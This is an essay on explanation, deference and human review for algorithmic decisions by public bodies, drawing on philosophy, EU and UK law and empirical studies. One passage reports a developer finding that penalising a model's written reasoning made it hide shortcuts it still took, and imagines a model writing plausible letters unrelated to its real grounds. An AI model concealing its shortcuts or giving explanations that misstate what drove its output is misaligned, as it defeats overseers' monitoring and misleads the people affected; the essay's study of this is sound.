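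This requirement is fairly definite about how much citizens must understand. They need to be able to find out what rules a model applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised each step, but they do not need to understand its mathematics. Officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected. This helps Lazar answer the worry that publishing a fraud model would teach people to evade it, since an agency could explain the sensitive parts to elected representatives in private. A claimant would gain little from that. The right Vredenburgh defends belongs to the individual, so it protects the claimant better, and Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary.

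Many people would choose an effective medicine that nobody can explain over a less effective one that doctors understand, and they might say the same about government. Lazar answers that trials can measure how well a medicine works, and that doctors and patients generally want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released, and the judge and defendant do not generally want the same thing. A welfare office falls between these cases because investigators can check the claims that a model flags, but an office trying to save money does not share the claimant's interests.

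In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right. They reject both a right to the reasons for a particular bureaucratic decision and a right grounded in public reason, the idea that the state must justify itself in terms all citizens can accept. According to a summary by the research group MINT, they think explanations can serve important purposes but find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The point about targeting has some force, because a claimant whose payment the office has wrongly stopped needs her money more than an account of the model, and a quick appeal might get it for her. But Vredenburgh observes that an appeals process does little for people who do not know whether they should appeal.

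### Three ways to explain a suspended payment

Suppose the welfare office suspends a claimant's payment because its model flagged her, and wants to explain the decision. Pamuk compares three kinds of explanation it could give. The sample letters and their figures are invented.

A *counterfactual* explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different result:

> Our system gave your claim a risk score of 81, and we suspend payment at 75. If you had reported your March earnings on time, your score would have been 57 and we would have kept paying you.

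With a counterfactual explanation, the claimant knows what to do next month, though the office has revealed almost nothing about the model. Defenders argue that such explanations let people make long-term plans, which is hard when a bureaucracy refuses claims without warning or remedy.

The office could instead disclose how the model works:

> Our system combines 600 decision trees, trained on 212,000 past investigations, and uses 143 inputs. The average score is 22. Three inputs raised yours: late reporting of earnings (+24), the number of days between your change of address and your change of bank account (+19), and past fraud in your postcode (+16).

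If the model is too complex to read directly, the office gets such figures from explanation software. This software often builds a simpler model that approximates the original, in which case the figures are only as accurate as the approximation.

Pamuk prefers a *system-level justification*, in which officials defend the whole arrangement:

> We introduced this system to reduce losses from undeclared earnings. Of every 100 people whose payments it suspends, we had overpaid about 40. We could halve the number of mistaken suspensions, but we would then miss a third of the overpayments. People with irregular earnings lose payments three times as often as people on fixed wages. The minister approved these terms in January and will answer for them in parliament in May.

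Counterfactuals and disclosure cover the individual result and the rule that produced it. A system-level justification covers the aim officials set, how developers trained the model to meet it, and who gains and loses across society. Software cannot produce this justification alone, because someone has to defend the choice of values.

Pamuk objects to counterfactuals because people have to accept them on authority. The claimant cannot see why late reporting matters so much, or whether another change would have suited her better, since the designers decided which counterfactual she would get. If she needs the money, she has little choice but to comply. The stakes would be higher if a child-protection agency used counterfactuals to tell parents how to get a child back. They might have to move house or start psychiatric treatment because of a result they could not question. Pamuk adds that compliance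 makes the system's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

When the details of an algorithm are disclosed, people come to depend on experts to interpret them. Few claimants would know what to make of being told that a change of bank account counts for 19 points. Officials often don't know either, so both must rely on specialists, who frequently work for the company that built the system and can choose what to emphasise. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores children in a Pennsylvania county for risk of maltreatment, is unusually open, with published methods and outside evaluations. Yet researchers still disagree about whether it is racially biased, and Pamuk finds that the county's officials have never publicly justified the choices behind its design.

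Pamuk's main example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool searches foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and the government revokes the visas of students the tool identifies. News outlets counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence, but Pamuk considers what each kind of explanation would have achieved. A student given a counterfactual might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases from her posts. Other students could then protect themselves by avoiding those phrases, which would give the government more control over what they say. Disclosure might produce a list of heavily weighted phrases, perhaps including verses from the Quran, and leave the public unsure whether the list showed bias. A system-level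 justification would require officials to state how they defined "terrorist" and "antisemitic", whose posts they used to train the tool, and how many mistaken revocations they would accept.

The visa case is especially favourable to Pamuk's argument because the counterfactual would push students to give up speech that a government should not police in this way. A letter advising a claimant to report her earnings on time also influences her behaviour, but the rules already required her to report them. How far a counterfactual subjects people to the state seems to depend on whether the state was entitled to regulate the conduct at all.

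Dependence on experts is not always objectionable either. People depend on lawyers to understand statutes, and it matters most whom the lawyer works for. Vredenburgh's free advocates would work for the claimant, which removes much of the danger Pamuk sees in specialists employed by the developer. Pamuk grants that correct counterfactuals widen what people can achieve and that disclosure is useful alongside other checks. A system-level justification would not help the claimant discover that the office had recorded the wrong date for her March report. The office could send her both a counterfactual and a justification, and both would be useful to her.

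Pamuk's best evidence that system-level justifications work comes from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to set A-level grades. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials explained that they wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. People could connect that choice to the students it hurt. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both resigned.

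The grading algorithm broke no law, followed rules, and had the education secretary's authorisation, so Pamuk thinks it would have passed Lazar's tests. Lazar could agree, because he separates whether officials use power properly from whether they use it for good ends, so a grading policy can be legitimate and still unfair. The protests may also owe as much to circumstances as to the explanation. Families across the country got the bad news at the same time, whereas a welfare office suspends people's benefits one by one, and those people may never find each other.

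### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human review of certain automated decisions and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes. The EU's highest court addressed the question in case C-203/22 in February 2025.

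A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, and a second court asked what the company now had to do.

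*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports a judgment that a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

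The case concerned a private company, but the GDPR binds public bodies too. A welfare office that sent only the disclosure letter would probably fall short, because the Court requires explanations to be concise and intelligible. The right covers the use of a person's own data, so the office would not have to defend its error rates or its treatment of people with irregular earnings. People who want a justification of the system as a whole still have to seek it through politics.

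### When a model explains itself

The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". An explanation can be clear and useful without meeting that requirement. Vredenburgh warns that simplified accounts of complex models can give people an illusion of understanding. Language models can create this illusion in a new way, by producing fluent reasons for their own outputs that a busy agency might be tempted to paste into its letters.

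Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described evidence against relying on this text. In one training run, developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The training changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts more reliably than whether it took them.

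The mistake happened in a single training run, so the figures don't show how often other models leave things out. But a public agency could create similar pressure without meaning to. If it trained a model to write explanations that claimants accept and lawyers approve, it would reward those explanations whether or not they were true. The model might learn to cite missing payslips in every letter while its flags still depended on postcodes.

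Human officials also give reasons other than the ones they acted on. Lazar responds that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking, by showing what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide. An agency that uses a language model can answer those questions from its own records, without asking the model. To find out what influenced a particular flag, it can change one item in the file, such as removing a doctor's letter, and rerun the case several times. If the flag disappears without the letter, that is better evidence that the letter mattered than the model's own explanation could be. The claimant's adviser could repeat the test.

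## May an official defer to a system she cannot explain?

Rerunning a case can show an officer that a doctor's letter affected a model's output, but not whether the letter deserved that much weight. She may still have to decide whether to act on a score she cannot explain. If she adopts the score because of where it came from, without judging the grounds herself, she defers to it. Chomanski argues that such deference can be acceptable, using five versions of a story about a queen who judges criminal cases.

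### Queen Oona and the sage

In *Ideal Queen*, Queen Oona carefully weighs all the evidence, finds the defendant guilty, and explains her reasons accurately and in a way anyone can follow. The defendant has no grounds for complaint. The principle is that a verdict is just if the judge reaches it carefully and explains it honestly.

*Non-ideal Queen* is more realistic. Oona is a little harsher when she is hungry, when her polo team has unexpectedly lost, or when the defendant is unattractive. She also wants to please the nobles and enrich her family. Chomanski bases much of this on research about real judges, including a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences after the local football team unexpectedly lost. People put up with Oona because the alternative is no justice at all. The principle is that we should compare a procedure with the available alternatives, which do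 not include the ideal.

In *Advisor*, Oona consults a court sage who looks at the same evidence and announces whether the defendant is guilty, and with what confidence, but never explains why. Oona still makes every decision. Trustworthy independent auditors find that she is more accurate with the sage's advice than without it. Chomanski thinks this is clearly an improvement, and compares Oona to a judge who sees a risk score before setting bail. On this principle, an official may use unexplained advice if it makes her more accurate and she keeps the final say.

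In *Know-how*, Oona has developed a feel for cases but cannot put it into words. The verdicts that feel right to her usually are right. She is now much more accurate than she was in *Advisor*, and Chomanski expects us to welcome this too. Greater accuracy can therefore make up for a judge's inability to give reasons.

In *Defer*, the auditors find that the sage alone is more accurate than Oona and the sage together. Oona starts adopting the sage's verdict whenever they disagree, which makes her exactly as accurate as she was in *Know-how*. In both cases she sometimes cannot give reasons. Chomanski concludes that anyone who accepts *Know-how* should accept *Defer*, on the principle that two procedures are equally acceptable if they are equally accurate and equally unexplained. If the sage is a computer model, an official may adopt its verdict over her own.

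### Is borrowed skill as good as one's own?

*Know-how* and *Defer* differ more than this argument implies. In *Defer*, if Oona gives way whenever she and the sage disagree, every verdict is the sage's. Her own study of the evidence cannot change any of them, so she has stopped participating in the trials she presides over. In *Know-how*, her judgment settles every case, even if she cannot describe how she reaches it.

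Her position towards the defendant also differs. With know-how, she has heard him and believes he is guilty, and she can look again if his lawyer points to something she missed. In *Defer*, the disputed cases are those in which she would have decided the other way on her own reading of the evidence. When she convicts in such a case, everything she could say about the evidence favours the defendant, and her only reason for convicting him is the sage's record.

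A good record is still a reason to defer, just as a pilot in cloud does well to trust her instruments over her sense of balance. But Stone and Mittelstadt would insist that the sage's record does not entitle the sage to send anyone to prison. Oona chose to defer and can change her mind, so nobody has seized her power. Whether she had the right to hand it over depends on the terms of her office, not on the sage's accuracy.

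Someone who finds *Defer* unacceptable can reverse the argument and conclude that *Know-how* is unacceptable too. A judge who tells a defendant that the verdict felt right gives an appeal court nothing to examine, however good her record is.

Chomanski's condition for deferring has a smaller gap. He says that officials may perhaps defer if we can be reasonably sure that the machine is more accurate than unaided human judgment. But in his story, the sage must also be more accurate than Oona is when she uses the sage's advice. If she did better with that advice than the sage did alone, deferring would make the verdicts worse.

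### Statistical and expert prediction

Real courts have no infallible auditors, so the argument depends on research that compares statistical predictions with those of experts. Bishop and Trout conclude from this research that, given the same evidence, statistical rules predict at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more so. They call this the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. They rely mainly on a search by William Grove and Paul Meehl that found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The experts always had at least as much information as the rules, and often more.

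*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that statistical methods had a modest average advantage over experts, being about 10 percent more accurate in studies of health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the statistical methods did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and the experts did in 6 to 16 percent. Experience did not remove the experts' disadvantage. The experts did relatively worse when the data included interviews, which is some evidence against the view that an officer will predict better after meeting the claimant, though there are other reasons to give a claimant a hearing.

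The older evidence on predicting crime was poor. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of earlier reviews, found that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before and that 89 percent had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for human predictions. Better evidence comes from *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgment, covering 45,673 judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after allowing for weaknesses in the studies.

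A tool can outperform people and still make many mistakes. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, an average of 41 in every 100 people whom tools rated at high risk of violence went on to commit a violent offence. About 91 in every 100 people rated low risk did not.

Comparing tools with working judges is harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026) reviews attempts to get around this problem. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts' random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime, mostly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of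 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. But Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts actually use, and found that it misclassified more defendants than the judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. The Golden Rule therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular tool will do better than judges.

Much of this evidence also concerns formulas that an official could explain. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal risk tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and they report mixed evidence that such methods predict crime better than older ones. The case for following a statistical rule that officials can explain is thus much stronger than the case for following one that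 nobody understands. Opaque models have more to offer where the data are text, images or sound. New Zealand's injury insurer, for example, could not have used a simple points formula to search medical notes and call transcripts.

### Do officials know their own reasons?

Deferring to a model sacrifices less transparency if human officials cannot give their real reasons either. Chomanski cites a study of bail judges who followed the prosecutors, and there are several similar studies. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, found that a simple rule predicted bail decisions in two British courts better than a model of due process did. The judges were "passing the buck" by relying on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark cases, where federal courts apply tests with up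 to thirteen factors but only two seem to affect the result.

*On the complexity of traffic judges decisions* did not reproduce Dhami's result. A simple rule fitted the traffic judges' decisions nearly as well as a model that weighed many factors. When two models fit about equally well, the fit does not show which one describes a judge's thinking. These studies give good grounds for distrusting stated reasons, but the evidence they offer about the real reasons is weaker.

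Dhami's result also illustrates a risk of deference, since the judges relied on earlier decisions that had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case. Each bench may have assumed that someone before it had examined the case properly. Using a model at the start of such a chain could improve the first decision, but the judge at the end would still add nothing to it.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. A human lender may approve a loan because he likes a well-dressed applicant and then invent a sound financial reason for it, and nobody can inspect the process in his brain. Young (2022) reports experiments suggesting that the double standard arises partly because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

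Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, and they point out that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. They object only to demands for a model's inner workings. They want algorithms to be explained at the level people usually use to justify their own actions, by naming a few considerations in favour. A welfare office that gave only a score would not meet even this standard.

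Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that an algorithm can be more dangerous than a person even when the two are equally transparent. Hill's reason is that hidden human processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas opaque models differ in their data and goals and change quickly. A claimant's adviser knows to watch for an officer who dislikes foreign accents, but she would hardly think to check whether a model penalizes people who change their address and bank account a few days apart. Hill exaggerates how uniform people are, since judges differ enormously even in asylum cases that courts assign at random. Still, unfamiliar errors are harder to catch, and an error in a shared model affects every office that uses it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only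 in two kinds of situation.

### Knowing and mere conformity

In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira offers another defence of deference, arguing that relying on guidance we cannot assess is an ordinary and valuable part of social life. This argument does not depend on the claim that people are opaque too.

A person can know two sorts of things about an instruction. *First-order* knowledge is knowing what counts as carrying it out. If the instruction is to close a door, this means knowing which door to close and when it is properly shut. *Higher-order* knowledge is knowing the reasons for the instruction, such as a draught in the room. A person who follows an instruction with both kinds of knowledge shows *knowing conformity*, and a person who follows it with only first-order knowledge shows *mere conformity*. A child who avoids the stove only because her parents said so shows mere conformity,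 but she escapes burns just as well as a child who understands heat.

Ferreira explains this with an "alternative method model", which has four parts. The first is a practice worth keeping up, such as lending to small businesses. The second is the practice's end in each situation, here approving the firms that are likely enough to repay. The third is a privileged method, which reaches that end through what makes it worth reaching, so the bank manager would study the firm's prospects. The fourth is an alternative method, which reaches the same end in a different way, such as an algorithm that compares the application with past loans. If the algorithm sorts applications well enough, the bank can continue lending even though nobody there can explain the algorithm's results.

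The bank then has what Ferreira calls a *division of deliberative labour*, in which people act on reasoning that someone or something else has done. Courts also divide labour this way when one court accepts another's conclusion without engaging with the reasoning behind it, sometimes because it doubts its own expertise. The legal scholar Yoav Dotan calls this "avoidance deference".

People who merely conform to guidance, without knowing the reasons for it, cannot tell when it will stop working. Some algorithms for diagnosing skin cancer learned to associate cancer with rulers, because rulers appeared more often in photographs of cancerous lesions. A doctor who merely conformed would not know to check for a ruler. Ferreira accepts that mere conformity is second-best but denies that it involves a trade-off, since people who refused to conform could achieve only what they could work out for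 themselves.

That is true of tasks no person could do, like comparing millions of declarations with payroll records. It is less true of suspending a payment, which officers did from the file before any model arrived. An office that tells them to follow the score therefore gives up understanding it used to have. Ferreira also assumes that the process works and has justifiable ends, and holds that it is still a division of labour if it is secret. In one of the paper's examples, party officials who depose a head of government are playing their part in political deliberation as much as anyone else. This may be right as a description, but it shows that having a part in a division of labour is different from having a right to coerce.

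### Doctors, forensic experts and models

Officials already defer to people whose reasoning they cannot check. A judge relies on a fingerprint examiner, and Ferreira notes that most patients could never spare the years needed to assess their doctor's advice.

A model's track record can be easier to check than a human expert's. An agency can compare thousands of the model's outputs with later findings, while a fingerprint examiner seldom learns for certain whether a match was correct. But the model's past accuracy may no longer be a guide to its current accuracy when the agency updates the model or claimants' circumstances change.

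Human experts respond better to questioning than inscrutable algorithms do. A defence lawyer can ask an examiner what would have changed her mind, and can call another examiner to contradict her. Ferreira accepts this difference and calls inscrutable algorithms a limiting case, in which no exchange of reasons is feasible. A language model will answer questions, but its answers may not accurately describe what produced its output.

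Doctors and models also differ in liability. A patient can sue a careless doctor, and a medical board can end her career, but no one can sanction a model in these ways. Ferreira replies that people chose the model's training data, target and role, and that we can hold its makers and users accountable for those choices. This reply is more convincing for a badly designed system than for a single mistaken suspension, where everyone involved can say that the model stayed within its expected error rate.

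A doctor also needs the patient's consent, while a welfare office acts without the claimant's. The office's model would therefore need more justification than a good doctor does, even if it matched the doctor in every other respect.

### Answering to the claimant

The main objection to deference is that an officer who stops a payment uses public power against someone and owes that person an answer. To answer, she has to state her grounds, listen to the reply, and change the decision if the reply is good.

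Suppose the claimant asks why her money has stopped. An officer who deferred to the system can say that her score was 81 and that scores above 75 are often right. That explains why the office trusts its model, but not what the claimant did or failed to do. She cannot show that she is an exception without knowing what counted against her. She also cannot persuade the officer with a new fact, because the officer never formed a view of the case that it might change.

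On this objection, the office wrongs the claimant even if the model is correct, because it has taken her income and nobody can justify taking it from her in particular. A more accurate model would lead to fewer mistaken suspensions but would not lessen this wrong. The objection fits Volkov's view that opacity undermines legitimacy by leading people to breach their duties. It also explains why "the model is accurate enough" is an incomplete answer. As Binns stresses, reasonable people disagree about the standards an algorithmic decision should meet, and the claimant may not share the office's.

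An official's reason gives the person affected something to disprove, which a score alone does not. Defenders can again point to officials who give reasons they did not act on, but the person can try to disprove those reasons too, as with the bail judges.

They can also say that the agency as a whole should answer, which may work for questions about the system's design and approval. For the individual suspension, a better reply is that the officer can look for grounds of her own. If she finds them, she can answer the claimant, but she is then deferring to the system only on where to look, not on whether to suspend.

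### When may the welfare officer defer?

Defenders of deference also set conditions. Chomanski requires reasonable assurance that the system is more accurate, and assumes that its decisions are not more biased. Ferreira requires that the practice be worthwhile and that the method achieve the practice's aim systematically, not by luck, and without undermining that aim in some other way. Mere conformity is also not enough where the participants' own understanding is part of the aim, as in education and, some argue, legal judgment.

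To meet the accuracy condition, the welfare office would have to investigate a random sample of claims, including ones the model passed, and compare the accuracy of the model alone with that of officers who use it as advice. It would also have to compare error rates across groups of claimants. Even then, the office could not decide from these figures alone whether to stop a claimant's money in the meantime. That decision depends partly on what the claimant would live on, which the model may not account for.

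The exception for legal judgment matters even more. A suspension looks like a legal judgment, since the officer applies a statute to someone's circumstances and the claimant may appeal. Choosing which file to open first looks much less like one, so the officer can reasonably open a file just because its score is high, provided the model has proved reliable enough to justify this and doesn't unfairly single out some groups.

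Once an officer has opened a flagged case, she needs a reason she can state. If payroll records show earnings in March that the claimant never declared, the officer can write to her about March, and the claimant can send a payslip. If the officer finds nothing, she should cancel the flag, even though the score may reflect a pattern she has missed. The office will lose some money to fraud as a result. On a mixed account of legitimacy, a large enough loss could justify an exception, such as a hold of a day or two when a criminal gang is draining accounts, with a quick hearing for anyone affected.

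An official has more freedom to defer when the model favours the claimant. If the model recommends an urgent advance and the official pays it because of the score, the claimant has suffered no loss that anyone must justify to her. If the payment turns out to be a mistake, the office can ask for the money back and tell the claimant why.

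## Does human review keep people in the decision?

In what lawyers call human review, a person examines an algorithm's output and can change the decision. An officer does this when she looks for her own grounds before stopping a payment. European law has treated human review as a main safeguard against automated decisions since 1995. It protects claimants only if the reviewer's judgment affects the result, and researchers have found that this judgment often has less effect than the law assumes.

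### What counts as control

The most careful account of what a person must contribute comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop one, starting from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. That theory holds that people are responsible for what they do if they guide it in a way that responds to reasons.

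The resulting account has two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition is that its results always lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A causal role is not enough for control, because someone may press the right button without being able to understand what the system can do.

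Suppose a claimant proves by letter to the welfare office that she declared her March earnings, but her payment stays suspended because the model has no input for the letter. The system has failed to track a fact that its purpose makes relevant. Now suppose the officer who signed the suspension did not know that the model often mistakes irregular earnings for fraud. The designers knew but assumed officers would catch the mistakes, and the manager who bought the model relied on the designers. They all contributed to the suspension, but none of them both understood the risk and was in a position to prevent it, so tracing fails too.

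Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A program that applies a written savings limit, and recalculates as soon as a claimant sends a new bank statement, might meet both without a reviewer. A reviewer may also be present without controlling anything, like an operator who reflexively pushes a button whenever a light goes on. Review matters more when the model cannot take in a new kind of fact, because the reviewer may be the only part of the system that can.

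### From the 1995 directive to the AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covered decisions that evaluated such things as a person's work, creditworthiness or conduct, and that had legal effects on the person or significantly affected them. The article restricted decisions made without people but did not specify what the people involved had to do, so its wording is narrower than the requirement of human review that Danaher describes.

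The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the word "solely" in its Article 22. It allows fully automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, and when EU or national law authorises them. In the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A welfare office would usually rely on the third, for which Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's preamble includes monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. It also recommends human intervention in every case, but it is not binding.

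An obvious way to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions is to have a person sign them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. This threatened to leave her without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

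The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

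SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so the ruling does not directly cover an office that runs its own model. Its reasoning still seems to count against an office whose officers confirm nearly every flag, because the Court considered what usually happened after a low score as well as who formally refused the loan.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under another article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet, because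 an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for systems of this kind and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 both tightened and loosened Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone no longer takes it outside the rules. But the Act also permits more solely automated decisions, as long as people receive information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit claims.

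### What reviewers do with a score

These laws assume that people can review algorithmic decisions effectively. To test that assumption, Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

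Green argues that the first of these does not reliably help, the second may do harm, and the third is very hard to achieve. One reason is automation bias. Psychologists have found that people who work with automated aids make errors of omission, missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, acting on a false alarm despite evidence against it. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Green cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

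In several experiments, people trusted an algorithm's wrong recommendations more when they were given an explanation of its output. An algorithm may also change what people prioritize, even when they reject its conclusion. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

Other officials often overrule algorithms, but not necessarily when the algorithm is wrong. American judges frequently reject a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which has kept detention rates higher than the tool's designers hoped. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, a kind of bias that a consistent rule might have avoided.

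Two survey experiments tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it, a pattern the researchers called *selective adherence*. The pattern did not appear in a later round with Dutch civil servants, held soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. Treating the two sources equally does not prove that people scrutinize them, however, because they may be too quick to accept both.

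Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, found a related pattern among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This is mildly encouraging when the algorithm is wrong and the officer's intuition is sound. But a fair algorithm will do little to correct an officer's prejudice, and an unfair one that agrees with the officer will seem to confirm it.

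Officials report deferring to algorithms less than research on automation bias would suggest. In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, frontline staff most commonly described combining the tool with their own judgment. Ignoring it was the second most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are weak evidence on this point, because people who defer to automated advice often do not notice it.

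### A glitch in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a fault in the screening tool used by Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. The tool, which Pamuk discusses, gives each report of suspected maltreatment a score from 1 to 20. After its launch in August 2016, some of its inputs were wrong, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the call workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

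The tool influenced the call workers, but they did not simply obey it. They sent about 45 percent of reports for investigation both before and after it arrived, but their choices came to match the scores more closely. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. Of the families investigated in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. So the call workers seem to have recognised real risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

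Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label, and 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. Outside the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear evidence that workers corrected inflated scores. This half of the study is less reassuring for a claimant falsely suspected of fraud, because inflated scores are the errors that hurt her.

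The study also measures errors against what the same model would have calculated from correct data, and that model can be wrong too. The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. It is unclear whether staff hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

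### Are two judges better than one?

A reviewer who catches some of a model's errors may introduce others, so the two together may do worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

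The effect of combining people with an AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

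This is a problem for the case for review, because agencies usually justify adopting a model by saying it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green, following the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", thinks finding mistakes can be harder than making the prediction unaided.

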